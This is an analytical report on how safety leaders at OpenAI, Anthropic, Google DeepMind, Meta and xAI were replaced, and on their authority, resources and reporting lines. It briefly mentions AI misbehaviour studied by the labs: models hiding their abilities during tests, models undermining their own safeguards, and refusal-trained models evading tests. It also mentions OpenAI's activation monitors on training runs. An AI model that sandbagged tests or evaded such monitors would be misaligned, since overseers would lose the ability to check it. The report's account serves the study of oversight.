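The three people who left OpenAI for Anthropic had all led safety work at OpenAI. Neither of the two who left Anthropic for OpenAI is known to have led a team at Anthropic, so OpenAI had to replace leaders while Anthropic had to replace only researchers. The list is too short to prove a general pattern, and it leaves out people whose moves the press didn't cover.

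Anthropic does not seem to have hired Leike, Schulman or Vallone to fill a vacancy. No known source names a predecessor for any of them, and the company was growing quickly, so it could use experienced people without waiting for someone to leave. OpenAI, by contrast, hired Scandinaro from a rival to fill an empty post.

Coxon's resignation message suggests one reason why safety staff might prefer Anthropic. He thought people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas those at Anthropic understood the risks but felt locked in a race. But he did not think either company was acting responsibly, and he left the industry. Anthropic can also lose safety specialists it has recruited from OpenAI. Schulman, for example, stayed for only about six months.

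### Google DeepMind

Anca Dragan, a researcher who came from the University of California, Berkeley, is most likely the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. *Personnel*, part of Longterm Wiki's online database, lists her as director of AI safety and alignment research from 2024. That is consistent with the lab creating an AI Safety and Alignment organisation early that year.

The database also marks its entry "unverifiable" after an automated check in May 2026. The AI model that ran the check had only one source, which covered the lab's top executives and research projects and so could neither confirm nor contradict a claim about a lower-ranking director. The label is therefore less reason to doubt the entry than it seems, but the entry is still weak evidence that Dragan held the job in late 2026.

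Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, part of a survey of AI safety research, lists Dragan among the lab's safety researchers, along with Rohin Shah, Neel Nanda and others. It names the teams but gives no job titles or dates for the researchers. The teams' work covers all three jobs that press reports about OpenAI tend to treat as one.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Risk Assessment team does roughly what OpenAI calls preparedness, and is responsible for the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules on severe risks. Its Mitigations team builds protections, much as OpenAI's Safety Systems does. Its alignment work includes amplified oversight, which resembles OpenAI's scalable oversight research, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its Loss of Control team tests whether models are misaligned and studies how to keep control of them if they are.

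Because DeepMind has so many teams, it could replace the leader of its preparedness work without changing its head of safety, and few outsiders would notice. The public would need to know who runs each team to tell whether the lab has had a handover comparable to those at OpenAI.

*The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced a change in Google DeepMind's top leadership on 5 August. Co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to *Sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind* (Nusca, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and now reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet.

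*Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves* (Jungco, 2026) covers the commercial side of the change and does not mention safety leadership. Google was under pressure to deliver its next major Gemini model, and a planned release had slipped. Some leaders in its cloud business welcomed Kavukcuoglu because they thought he would help sell the technology. Several senior engineers, including Jeff Dean, left at the same time to start a company.

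Kavukcuoglu's promotion could still affect the safety teams, though it isn't evidence that Google DeepMind has a new head of safety. Whoever leads those teams may now have to take disagreements about a release to an executive whose job is to release products. It is unclear whether the head of safety reports directly to Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis kept responsibility for long-term AGI strategy, so safety staff may still be able to take their concerns to him.

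No known source reports a handover in DeepMind's safety leadership since 2024. The lab may have kept the same people, unlike OpenAI, where the head of preparedness has changed three times in that period. But a handover could also have gone unreported. Reporters have followed OpenAI's safety staff especially closely, and even OpenAI left several changes unannounced. A DeepMind director is fairly junior within Alphabet, and could move to other work without either company announcing it.

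Dated author lists on the lab's safety papers would help show whether its safety leaders have stayed in their jobs or the lab has poorly disclosed changes, since a leader who changes jobs will usually stop appearing on them. This evidence would be imperfect because papers often come out long after the work.

### xAI and Meta

Meta's main reorganisation came before the OpenAI departures. The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the generative AI product group, and others went to AI infrastructure. This was absorption because the staff stayed at Meta and the company said it would keep investing in responsible AI. The former members could influence products from inside the teams that built them, but they no longer shared a manager whose main job was to raise objections.

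Meta kept at least one specialist post when it broke up the team. If Chloé Bakalar, its chief ethicist, moved straight to OpenAI in August 2025, she stayed at Meta for well over a year after the break-up. It is not known who, if anyone, replaced her.

Responsible AI work also covered issues such as fairness, so whoever took it over would not necessarily be in charge of severe risks. In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The framework left the review of those risks to senior decision-makers and did not create a named post like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so an outsider could miss a handover. Meta may have changed these arrangements since.

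The only known changes at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are departures. CNN reported in January 2026 that three safety staff, including the head of product safety, had recently announced they were leaving. The company was then being criticised because its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images of real people. The following month, a former employee told The Verge that safety was a dead organisation at xAI.

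That is harsher than anything former staff have said publicly about Anthropic's safety teams, but it comes from one anonymous person, who may not know what xAI did after they left. The January departures came shortly before the remark, so the former employee may have been describing a gap that xAI later filled. Neither report establishes who took over product safety, and reports from early 2026 can't show whether the post was still vacant that December.

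## Do successors come from safety work or from product work?

Of nine people who took over safety posts at OpenAI and Anthropic, at least eight had done some safety work in the previous five years. Only two had clearly spent most of those years on safety. Dylan Scandinaro had spent most of them in product management, and the other six were general machine-learning researchers or had moved between fields.

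### How to sort a career

Job titles are a poor guide to whether a successor came from safety or product work, because a "member of technical staff" at an AI lab could be doing almost anything. A better test is what the person mainly worked on in the five years before taking the post. Careers fall into five categories under this test.

- Safety research: studying or reducing harm from AI models, including alignment and tests for dangerous abilities.
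- General machine-learning research: making models more capable, or finding out how they learn.
- Product or applied engineering: deciding what a product should do, or building it.
- Policy: working on the rules that companies or governments should set for AI.
- Mixed: no single field clearly takes up more than half of the five years, or the known dates don't settle the matter.

Doctoral research counts as work. Earlier jobs are worth knowing about but don't affect the category.

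Five years is an arbitrary choice. A shorter period would give more weight to the most recent job, which is usually the one headlines mention. A ten-year period would reach back to a time when very few people had jobs in AI safety.

### Scandinaro's nine months at Anthropic

Scandinaro is the hardest person to classify, because the press described him by his latest job. The Decoder said he had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. Tang specified AGI safety in *OpenAI names Dylan Scandinaro, who worked on AGI safety at Anthropic*, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East called him an "AI Safety Veteran" in its headline.

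According to StartupTalky, which took the dates from his LinkedIn profile, he was at Anthropic from May 2025 to February 2026. Before that, starting in September 2022, he was a product manager at Google DeepMind, where he worked on synthetic data (training material that software generates, often using another AI model) for Gemini, Google's main family of models. He had also worked at Everyday Robots, a robotics project at Google's parent company, at the data-analysis company Palantir, and at Unity, which makes software for building video games. The article gives no dates for these three jobs.

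Scandinaro spent nine of the 60 months before his appointment at Anthropic and 32 at Google DeepMind, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. He belongs in the product category because product management would make up more than half of the total even if he had worked on safety for all 19 of those months, which seems unlikely given his other employers.

Scandinaro's LinkedIn dates may be slightly oversimplified. Google created Google DeepMind in April 2023 and announced Gemini the following month, so he must have started on other work. If that work was research, the calculation could change, but his listed title for the whole period is product manager.

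"Product" may also be a misleading description of his work. Someone who manages synthetic data for a large model helps decide which examples it learns from, which is much closer to research than designing an app's interface. His job probably also involved getting researchers and engineers on different teams to agree on priorities, which OpenAI's job listing for the head of preparedness asked for. OpenAI may have chosen him partly because of his product experience.

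His work at Anthropic is harder to assess. Tang's description of it as "AGI safety" could well be accurate, since Anthropic gives the title "member of technical staff" to people with very different jobs. But none of these accounts describes a project he worked on there. It is fair to say that he came from a safety job, but the accounts don't support calling him a veteran of the field.

### Dave Orr, introduced by his product work

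Anthropic hired Dave Orr as its head of safeguards around August 2025. The Information introduced him by his product work, saying he had led Google's efforts to build large language models into its voice assistant, Google Assistant. He succeeded Vinay Rao, who had left in April to become chief technology officer of ROOST, a nonprofit that develops online safety tools.

Orr also has a background in safety, which his work on the assistant alone would not suggest. Stanford Law School's *David Orr*, a speaker page that appears to be about the same man, gives his job as director of engineering for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. On his forum profile, Orr sums up his time there as "GDM safety work" and does not mention the assistant.

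Orr's biography on the Stanford page describes him as a product manager who teaches computers to understand human languages. It also lists work as a start-up founder, angel investor and internet search researcher. The biography is probably older than the job title above it. Orr has to go under "mixed" because there are no dates for either Google job, though he had more senior safety experience than Scandinaro when he was hired from outside.

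### The people OpenAI promoted

Joshua Achiam and Johannes Heidecke are the two successors who clearly came from safety research. Zeff reported that Achiam had spent nine years researching safety by July 2026, so he had done about seven when he took over Mission Alignment. Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and had done about three years of safety work when he became head of safety systems.

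Saachi Jain came to safety work from university research. On a personal website, Jain describes leading the team that trains OpenAI's released models to be safe and reliable. The team studies how to teach models to reason about safety, how to make their confidence match their accuracy, and how they deceive.

Before that, Jain did a doctorate at MIT on how machine-learning systems represent data and pick up biases from it. Several of the resulting papers were about finding where image-recognition models fail. Jain's adviser was Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's first head of preparedness. Jain's work on computer vision for Tesla's Autopilot came before the doctorate and falls outside the five-year period. The website doesn't say when Jain joined OpenAI, and the doctorate may account for about half the period, so "mixed" is the cautious label. Anyone who counts research on model failures as safety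 research would put Jain in the safety category.

Mia Glaese's work is also hard to separate into safety and product. At DeepMind in 2022, Glaese led research on Sparrow, a chatbot that people rated against written rules of behaviour. At OpenAI, Glaese's teams have worked on more than alignment. Summify lists Codex among their subjects, while Buteau's *Lessons from Mia Glaese*, compiled from papers and podcasts, lists capability evaluations instead.

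Evaluations can serve both safety and product work. According to Buteau, Glaese advised that human experts should check whether a coding task is broken when models keep failing it. A company needs to know this both to measure how good its coding product is and to test for dangerous skills, because a broken test could make a model that is good at hacking look harmless. Glaese goes under "mixed" because the teams' work went beyond safety, and it is unclear how Glaese divided time between them.

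Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had a more conventional industry career and also counts as "mixed". He split the five years before he took over preparedness between responsible AI at Facebook, LinkedIn and OpenAI.

John Schulman worked mainly on reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, and on training the models behind ChatGPT. That makes him a general researcher with some product experience. ChatGPT learned partly from people's ratings of its answers, a method that alignment researchers had helped develop to make models do what people want. The method also made ChatGPT popular, but someone who counts it as alignment work could call Schulman a safety researcher.

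### Kaplan, and two earlier leaders

Jared Kaplan, a physicist by training, helped found Anthropic after his work on scaling laws. He then worked on Constitutional AI, which is both a safety method and a way to train a useful assistant. Most of his best-known work in the five years before he became Responsible Scaling Officer was about how to build and train models, so he fits best under general research. He is a borderline case, because Anthropic's founders would say they study powerful models to make them safe.

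Mądry and Lilian Weng led OpenAI's preparedness and safety systems teams, respectively, when the teams were new. Mądry was an academic known for research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model err. Weng joined OpenAI to work on robotics and later ran an applied research group, whose projects included a tool for detecting harmful content. Neither had spent most of the previous five years in a job devoted to preventing severe harm from AI, so a successor with Candela's background was less of a break than it would have been if they had been lifelong safety specialists.

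### What the careers add up to

Mądry and Weng are in the table for comparison, but not in the count.

| Person | Post taken | Main work in the five years before | Category | Any safety work? | Any product work? | Hired from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman | Alignment lead, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning; training ChatGPT | General research | Arguable | Yes | Inside |
| Kaplan | Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic | Scaling laws; Constitutional AI | General research | Yes | None known | Inside |
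| Achiam | Head of Mission Alignment, OpenAI | Safety research | Safety research | Yes | None known | Inside |
| Heidecke | Head of safety systems, OpenAI | Safety analysis and research | Safety research | Yes | None known | Inside |
| Candela | Head of preparedness, OpenAI | Responsible AI at Facebook; LinkedIn | Mixed | Yes | Yes | Inside |
| Glaese | Head of alignment, then of all safety teams, OpenAI | Alignment, human data, evaluations, Codex | Mixed | Yes | Yes | Inside |
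| Jain | Interim head of safety systems, OpenAI | Doctorate on model failures; safety training | Mixed | Yes | None known | Inside |
| Orr | Head of safeguards, Anthropic | Google Assistant; safety engineering | Mixed | Yes | Yes | Google |
| Scandinaro | Head of preparedness, OpenAI | Product management for Gemini data | Product | Yes | Yes | Anthropic |
| Mądry (comparison) | Head of preparedness, OpenAI | Academic research on fooling models | General research | Arguable | None known | MIT, on leave |
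| Weng (comparison) | Head of safety systems, OpenAI | Robotics; applied research | Mixed | Yes | Yes | Inside |

Two of the nine successors had worked mainly as safety researchers, two as general researchers and one in product. Four had mixed backgrounds, and none came from policy.

A looser rule would count any safety job or major safety project in the five years. By that rule, eight of the nine had worked on safety, or all nine if Schulman's work on learning from human ratings is included. The same rule has to apply to product work, and five of the nine had done some of that too. A lab defending its appointments and a critic of them could therefore both cite accurate figures.

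Seven of the nine successors were appointed from inside the lab, including Candela, who already worked at OpenAI but had spent most of the five years at other companies. Five of the seven had already been working in safety at the lab. The other two, Schulman and Kaplan, were co-founders who moved from research. The two outside hires, Scandinaro and Orr, had both been product managers at Google.

That may be a coincidence, or it may reflect what labs look for in candidates for these posts. A lab that promotes someone from a safety team gets safety experience without having to make it a requirement. When it hires from outside, it may want proof that the person can run a large project, and product managers have plenty of that.

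OpenAI's internal appointees came from a fairly small circle. Jain's website lists *Deliberative Alignment*, a paper on training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. Its authors include Jain, Heidecke, Glaese and Andrea Vallone. Such ties probably make a handover easier, since the new leader already knows the methods and the staff, but they also make the successor more likely to share the predecessor's blind spots.

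### Do labs replace safety people with product people?

Jan Leike's complaint about "shiny products" was about OpenAI's priorities and is not evidence that labs give safety posts to product people. Testing that claim requires comparing each successor with the person who previously held the post.

The clearest example of someone from another field replacing a safety researcher is Schulman, who took over alignment from Leike. Schulman had helped build OpenAI's most successful product, but as a researcher. If Glaese later took over the post, either directly from Schulman or after someone else had held it, it went back to a person with more safety experience than Schulman.

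In safety systems, Heidecke replaced Weng, which goes against the claim because Heidecke had a stronger safety background. Jain, who came next, had led safety training. At Anthropic, Kaplan replaced Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer. The two had worked together on the scaling laws, so their careers were very similar.

The Preparedness post best fits the claim. It went from an academic to Candela, a manager with long experience at large internet companies, and then to Scandinaro, a former product manager. But Candela had led responsible AI work, and Scandinaro came directly from a safety job. Scandinaro also didn't displace a safety specialist, because the post had been empty for more than ten months. We would need to know more about Rao's earlier career to judge Orr's appointment in this way.

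None of these handovers is a clear case of a lab replacing a career safety researcher with someone mainly from product work. About half of the successors do have product experience. This is not very surprising, since labs want safety leaders who can work with the teams that release models, and many people in the industry have helped build a product at some point.

Nine people are too few to support a general rule. If they were a random sample of a much larger number of appointments, the 95% confidence interval would run from under 1% to 48% for the share of successors coming mainly from product work, and from 3% to 60% for the share coming from safety research. Glaese and Jain could also reasonably be moved from "mixed" to "safety research", which would raise the number of safety researchers from two to four.

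The nine successors are not a random sample either. Seven worked at OpenAI, where the same few executives probably made most of the choices, and the press is more likely to report a famous co-founder's appointment than a quiet promotion. The sample excludes Sandhini Agarwal because chairing a committee is a different job from running a team.

The count also leaves out every post that a lab closed or never visibly refilled, such as OpenAI's head of ethics. A lab that appointed only safety researchers would score very well on this measure even if it steadily cut the number of safety posts.

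### Where reassigned leaders went

Four of OpenAI's safety leaders moved to other work inside the company. Their new jobs are better evidence of what OpenAI wanted from experienced staff, or of what the leaders wanted for themselves, than of who replaced them.

| Person | Old post | Next job at OpenAI | How close it was to safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | Head of preparedness | AI reasoning research | Partly related |
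| Candela | Head of preparedness | Healthcare intern, then head of recruiting | Mostly separate |
| Achiam | Head of Mission Alignment | Chief futurist | Related, but about society more than models |
| Scandinaro | Head of preparedness | Work on self-improving AI | Close |

Mądry's move looks like a transfer from safety to making models more capable, though reasoning research can also help safety. The method in *Deliberative Alignment*, which his former student worked on, depends on models that can reason. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, presented the move as a removal, and "onetime" hints at a falling-out. It is not known how much of Mądry's own work went into safety after the move.

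Candela asked for his new job, so his path is weak evidence of what OpenAI does with safety leaders when the company chooses. Achiam's path is more ambiguous, because Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist* made the change sound like a promotion, although he had lost his team. Scandinaro stayed closest to his old subject, but TNW did not report that he had a team to lead.

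None of the four is known to have run another safety team at OpenAI afterwards. Leike, Schulman and Vallone all moved to alignment work at Anthropic, although Schulman did not stay long. Among these seven people, those who changed companies were more likely to stay in safety research than those who changed jobs within OpenAI.

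## Do successors keep the authority their predecessors had?

At OpenAI, where there is the most evidence, most successors seem to have had less authority than their predecessors. The head of safety systems probably went from one reporting level below Sam Altman to three levels below him during 2026, and the preparedness team lost rights that OpenAI had earlier given it in writing. Mia Glaese is the likely exception, since her joint post over research and safety may give her more authority than a separate head of safety had.

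Authority can mean several things, and outsiders can at least partly check five of them:

- Reporting steps: how many moves up the organisation chart it takes to reach the chief executive. Someone who reports directly to Altman is one step away.
- Decision rights: the formal power to approve, delay or block a training run or release, or to be consulted before it.
- Range of risks: the kinds of harm the post covers.
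- Resources: the staff and computing power its holder can use.
- Permanence: how long holders stay, how quickly the company replaces them, and whether the post survives.

A successor can gain authority on one measure and lose it on another. The list leaves out personal standing because outsiders can't observe it. Altman's promise to work "very closely" with Dylan Scandinaro may, while it lasted, have given Scandinaro more authority than any formal right.

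### From one step to three

Altman oversaw OpenAI's safety and security teams himself until about late March 2026. The Information reported that he then passed safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the president. Altman wanted to concentrate on supply chains, data centres and raising capital.

The source for that report here is Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), which is careless in places. It says "more than half" of AGI safety staff left, where Fortune said "nearly half", and its comment on what a "CRO" traditionally does fits a chief risk officer better than a chief research officer. But a reporting line is hard to misreport, and Chen's memo that July is consistent with his being in charge of safety.

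Some links in the chain are better supported than others.

| Link | Source | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Johannes Heidecke to Altman, until about March 2026 | Intelligibberish, relaying The Information | Inferred; Altman oversaw the safety teams directly, but the article does not name Heidecke as reporting to him |
| Heidecke to Chen, from about March 2026 | Intelligibberish, relaying The Information | Fair; the article covers "safety" as a whole |
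| Saachi Jain to Glaese, from July 2026 | Zeff, from Chen's memo | Good |
| Glaese to Chen, from July 2026 | aidatumpoint | Weak source, but Chen runs research and announced Glaese's new post |
| Chen to Altman | No direct statement known | Inferred from Altman's handing safety to Chen |

*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article by aidatumpoint that criticizes the change, is the only source that explicitly describes the link between Glaese and Chen.

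If all five links are correct, the head of safety systems was one level below Altman at the start of the year, two in the spring and three from July. The July change is the most certain, because Zeff saw the memo that put Glaese above Jain. The count for early 2026 is less certain. If Heidecke already had a manager between him and Altman, the post dropped fewer levels than it appears to have.

Preparedness has also moved further from Altman in the reporting line. The research leaders who now cover severe risks report to Jain, which puts them four steps below Altman. Scandinaro was probably two steps below Altman when he started in February, assuming he reported to Heidecke, as the job advertisement implied without naming anyone.

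Extra reporting steps matter most when time is short. If a tester finds a serious fault ten days before a launch, each manager on the way up may want to check the finding, ask for another test or tone down the warning, and any of these could take several days.

The head of safety systems is now further from Altman in the reporting chain, but it is harder to say how much influence was lost as a result. Reporting to a research chief who has time to listen may be more useful than reporting to a chief executive who is busy with data centres. Staff can also bypass the chain through the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which sends its recommendations straight to the company's leadership.

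### Who can overrule whom?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the rules on decisions. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), was in force for most of Aleksander Mądry's time as head of preparedness and all of Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's. OpenAI published the second version in April 2025, so Scandinaro worked under that one.

| Party | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
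| Preparedness team | Runs tests and scores risks; reports monthly to the SAG, management and the board; can propose rule changes and request an urgent review | Not named among the decision-making parties |
| Leader of the safety organisation | Not named | Oversees the framework in partnership with the SAG |
| SAG | Assesses each case and recommends action | Also approves threat models and settles whether a model falls under the framework |
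| Management (the chief executive or a delegate) | Makes the final decision; can act without the SAG | Same; also accepts any remaining risk and provides resources |
| Board | Can reverse management's decision | Same, with its Safety and Security Committee reviewing decisions |

Neither version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives a safety leader a veto. Under both, management can overrule the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and the board can overrule management. The SAG also can't "filibuster" under either version, meaning it can't hold up a decision by withholding its advice.

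The preparedness team had some useful rights under the first version, which OpenAI illustrated with an imaginary case. The team discovers a better way of prompting a model and forecasts that the next one will reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity within six months. It asks for an urgent review. The SAG and the chief executive agree, and OpenAI has to stop training the model until safeguards bring the risk down. The chief executive could have refused, but the team could put its evidence on the agenda, and the board would have received the papers without asking.

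In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote only that "we can request a fast track", without specifying who "we" meant. It also dropped the monthly report to the board. Neither version mentions the head of preparedness by title, so the head's rights came from the team, and any later head has less authority as a result of these changes.

Leaving a team out of a document does not forbid it from doing anything. Scandinaro may have briefed the board regularly, and the advertisement for his job promised ownership of the whole preparedness strategy. But if managers had stopped inviting him to those briefings, they would not have broken any rule.

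A safety leader can also no longer oppose a release simply by pointing to a score. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. The standard is now whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is a matter of judgement. OpenAI had a technical reason for the change. It considered the old method flawed because it repeated the same tests on the safeguarded model. A model that has learned to refuse test questions could score well and still give dangerous answers to someone who knows how to get around the refusals. The new standard is probably better, but a safety leader who wants to stop a release now has to persuade others that the safeguards are inadequate.

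OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gained some of the authority the preparedness team lost, but it also became slightly more dependent on management. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework said that leadership would appoint the group's members in consultation with the board. The 2025 version doesn't mention consulting the board.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 does not give anyone more authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report on OpenAI's restructuring, calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. According to the report, the new framework does not make the SAG responsible for judging threat models, capability thresholds or safeguards. The SAG presumably keeps those duties in practice, because OpenAI still relies on the Preparedness Framework.

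OpenAI has promised to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite could change all this, but no new version is known to have come out by early December.

In the meantime, OpenAI had to apply its existing rules to the Astra model. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The company paused some of the work on Astra and suspended its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and rated Astra as Critical four days later. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising safeguards that should already have been in its framework. OpenAI could answer that it did specify safeguards, in a separate post. Either way, no safety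 leader had a written right to insist that the new rules be finished first.

The clearest known use of a formal power to delay was by the board's committee. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk v. Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and that nobody pushed back.

Formal rights may not be the main problem. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning, blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, a successor with stronger formal rights would still have to use them against the launch schedule.

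### Fewer risks for preparedness, more for the head of safety

Mądry's team tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy or improve itself. The team was also responsible for looking for dangers nobody had listed yet, which OpenAI called "unknown unknowns".

By the time Scandinaro arrived, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked, and self-improvement was the only part of model autonomy it still tracked. It had moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics, along with a model's ability to act alone for long periods or to survive and spread without help. It had also added to that list models that hide their abilities during tests and models that undermine their own safeguards. So the range of risks covered narrowed less than a count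 of the tracked categories suggests.

Persuasion is the clearest example of a risk that OpenAI removed from its safety framework, and Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) put it in the headline. In 2023 OpenAI worried about a model that could sway people as effectively as someone able to change a whole country's direction. In April 2025 it said that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions. It said it would rely on its usage policies and on investigations of misuse.

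OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed to meet. One criterion requires harm to be immediate or impossible to repair, and a slow shift in public opinion might not qualify. This requirement is a reasonable way to keep a team focused on sudden disasters, but after persuasion was excluded, the head of preparedness no longer had a formal reason to test for manipulation.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation and nuclear risks, so someone has to assess both for legal purposes. OpenAI has not said publicly whether that person works on preparedness.

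The role of Safety Systems leader, by contrast, has grown. In 2023 the team concentrated on deploying models safely. Jain now oversees the three research leaders for severe risks as well as the rest of the organisation's work, and since the end of July there has been no known head of preparedness between Jain and those leaders. Jain therefore covers more than Lilian Weng did at the beginning, with less time for each subject. Scandinaro's responsibilities have shrunk from all the tracked risks to one.

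### What happened to the 20%?

No safety leader at OpenAI has received a more generous public promise of resources than Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. In a 2023 update for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI wrote that it planned to dedicate "20% of the compute we had secured by June 2023" to their Superalignment team.

The date fixed the amount promised to the team at a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. If the company's computing power later grew fivefold, the promised amount would fall to 4% of the total.

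Superalignment never received the computing power it was promised, Fortune reported in an article that Obsolete cites. It is less clear how badly OpenAI broke the promise, because the update sets no timetable. The team had a four-year goal but lasted only about ten months. If OpenAI had spread the computing power evenly over the four years, the team would have received about a fifth of it before closing. But Leike reportedly struggled to get resources while the team existed, so a slow schedule probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

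There is no known public commitment to give the rest to John Schulman, who took over alignment, or to anyone after him. In this respect, Schulman inherited less than Leike had been promised, though perhaps not much less than Leike actually received.

Schulman also inherited fewer people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune that August that only about 16 of roughly 30 staff working on AGI safety remained. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Fortune named eight of those who had left, including Schulman.

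The figure is Kokotajlo's own estimate, made four months after he left the company, although he still had friends there. He counted how many of the original group were left, so the figure excludes anyone OpenAI hired in the meantime, and he also left out people who worked on the safety of existing products. OpenAI did not dispute the numbers in its statement to Fortune, saying only that it was proud of its record. He was probably right that the group shrank sharply, but his estimate doesn't cover everyone who worked on safety at OpenAI.

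No comparable count exists for 2026, but there is a new figure for computing power. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring on all reinforcement learning for its most capable models. The monitors are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word), and OpenAI wants them to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The monitoring uses roughly 20% extra computing power, which Constantin describes as "a fifth of the machine". If the 20% is added to the computing power for the run itself, it is about a sixth of the total.

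The two 20% figures have little in common. The 2023 promise would have given two safety leaders a stock of computing power for research of their choice. The computing power used for monitoring grows automatically with each training run it covers, which makes it harder to forget, but Jain can't redirect it to a new experiment. OpenAI also told reporters that it was putting more computing power into understanding how its models reason and act, but Axios reported no amount.

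Under the 2025 framework, management is responsible for providing the resources. A safety leader who runs short has to ask for more, and no known rule sets a minimum. Alignment leaders have therefore lost a guarantee they had in 2023, though OpenAI may well spend more on safety in total now.

### Ten months without a head of communications

OpenAI went more than ten months without a head of preparedness in 2025 and early 2026. That gap may not reflect neglect, because the company took about as long to replace its head of communications, a post it cared about enough to pursue one of Uber's highest-ranking executives. Hannah Wong left that post in January 2026, and OpenAI did not announce a successor until November, according to *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (Forlini, 2026).

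| Post | Left vacant | Who covered the work | Permanent successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of preparedness | July 2024 | No gap known | Candela, at once |
| Head of preparedness | March 2025 | The SAG and several teams | Scandinaro, after more than ten months |
| Head of preparedness | End of July 2026 | Research leaders under Jain | None known after four months |
| Head of safety systems | November 2024 | Unknown | Heidecke, within about two months |
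| Head of safety systems | July 2026 | Jain, as interim head | Unclear whether Jain is permanent |
| Head of ethics | July 2026 | Several research teams, according to OpenAI | None known after more than four months |
| Head of communications | January 2026 | Chris Lehane, as interim leader | Jill Hazelbaker, after ten months |
| Chief revenue officer | August 2026 | No gap known | Dali Rajic, at once |
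| Chief marketing officer | First half of 2026 | Gary Briggs, as interim chief | Not known |
| Chief operating officer | First half of 2026 | Denise Dresser took most of the duties | None known |

OpenAI handled the two ten-month vacancies differently. It offered the communications job in the spring to Hazelbaker, who declined. The company then hired a recruiting firm over the summer and eventually persuaded its first choice to take the job. Lehane led the team throughout. For the preparedness job, OpenAI showed no public sign of a search for about nine months and named no interim head.

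Business posts are sometimes merged into other executives' jobs. When Brad Lightcap moved from chief operating officer to special projects, most of his work went to Dresser, who stayed on as revenue chief. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, went on medical leave at the same time, and Brockman took over the product teams. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* reported these changes from a single memo that set out the new responsibilities. The marketing chief, Kate Rouch, also stepped down then and named an interim replacement, Briggs, who would recruit a permanent one.

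OpenAI named someone to cover the work in each of the four business cases. It did the same when Heidecke left, but not when Candela did, and in the ethics case it mentioned only "several" teams. The difference may be due more to the departing person's rank than to the subject of their work. A chief revenue officer is a top executive, while the head of preparedness ran a small team inside another department, and the press seldom reports who replaces a sales manager two or three levels down.

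Short terms also occur outside safety. Dresser left after eight months, according to TNW, which is as long as Candela spent as head of preparedness. Preparedness stands out because three heads in a row stayed for nine months or less. Each successor had to learn the job, gain other managers' trust and build a plan, and left the role before the framework's next yearly review would normally have been due.

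The heads of preparedness have had little security by this measure, and each served for less time than the one before. Heidecke's 20 months in safety systems were more typical. It is too early to judge Jain, who starts with an interim title and so in a weaker position than Heidecke did.

### Does Glaese's joint post make up the difference?

Jain took over Heidecke's job, but Glaese now leads all of OpenAI's safety teams, which Heidecke did not do. Glaese may therefore be the better person to compare with Heidecke. If so, safety may have gained influence from the July change.

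Glaese is two reporting levels below Altman, as Heidecke was in the spring. The most senior safety post moved one level further from Altman in 2026, when he handed safety to Chen. Glaese's responsibilities are also broader than Heidecke's were, because they include alignment as well as safety systems and preparedness.

The strongest argument that Glaese has at least as much authority as earlier safety leaders concerns resources. A vice-president of research can probably get researchers and computing time for a safety problem without asking another department, although OpenAI has published no figures for what Glaese controls. Glaese's title is also permanent, while Jain's was interim. Chen said that he wanted safety work to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. OpenAI had not promised this to the head of safety systems in any earlier announcement.

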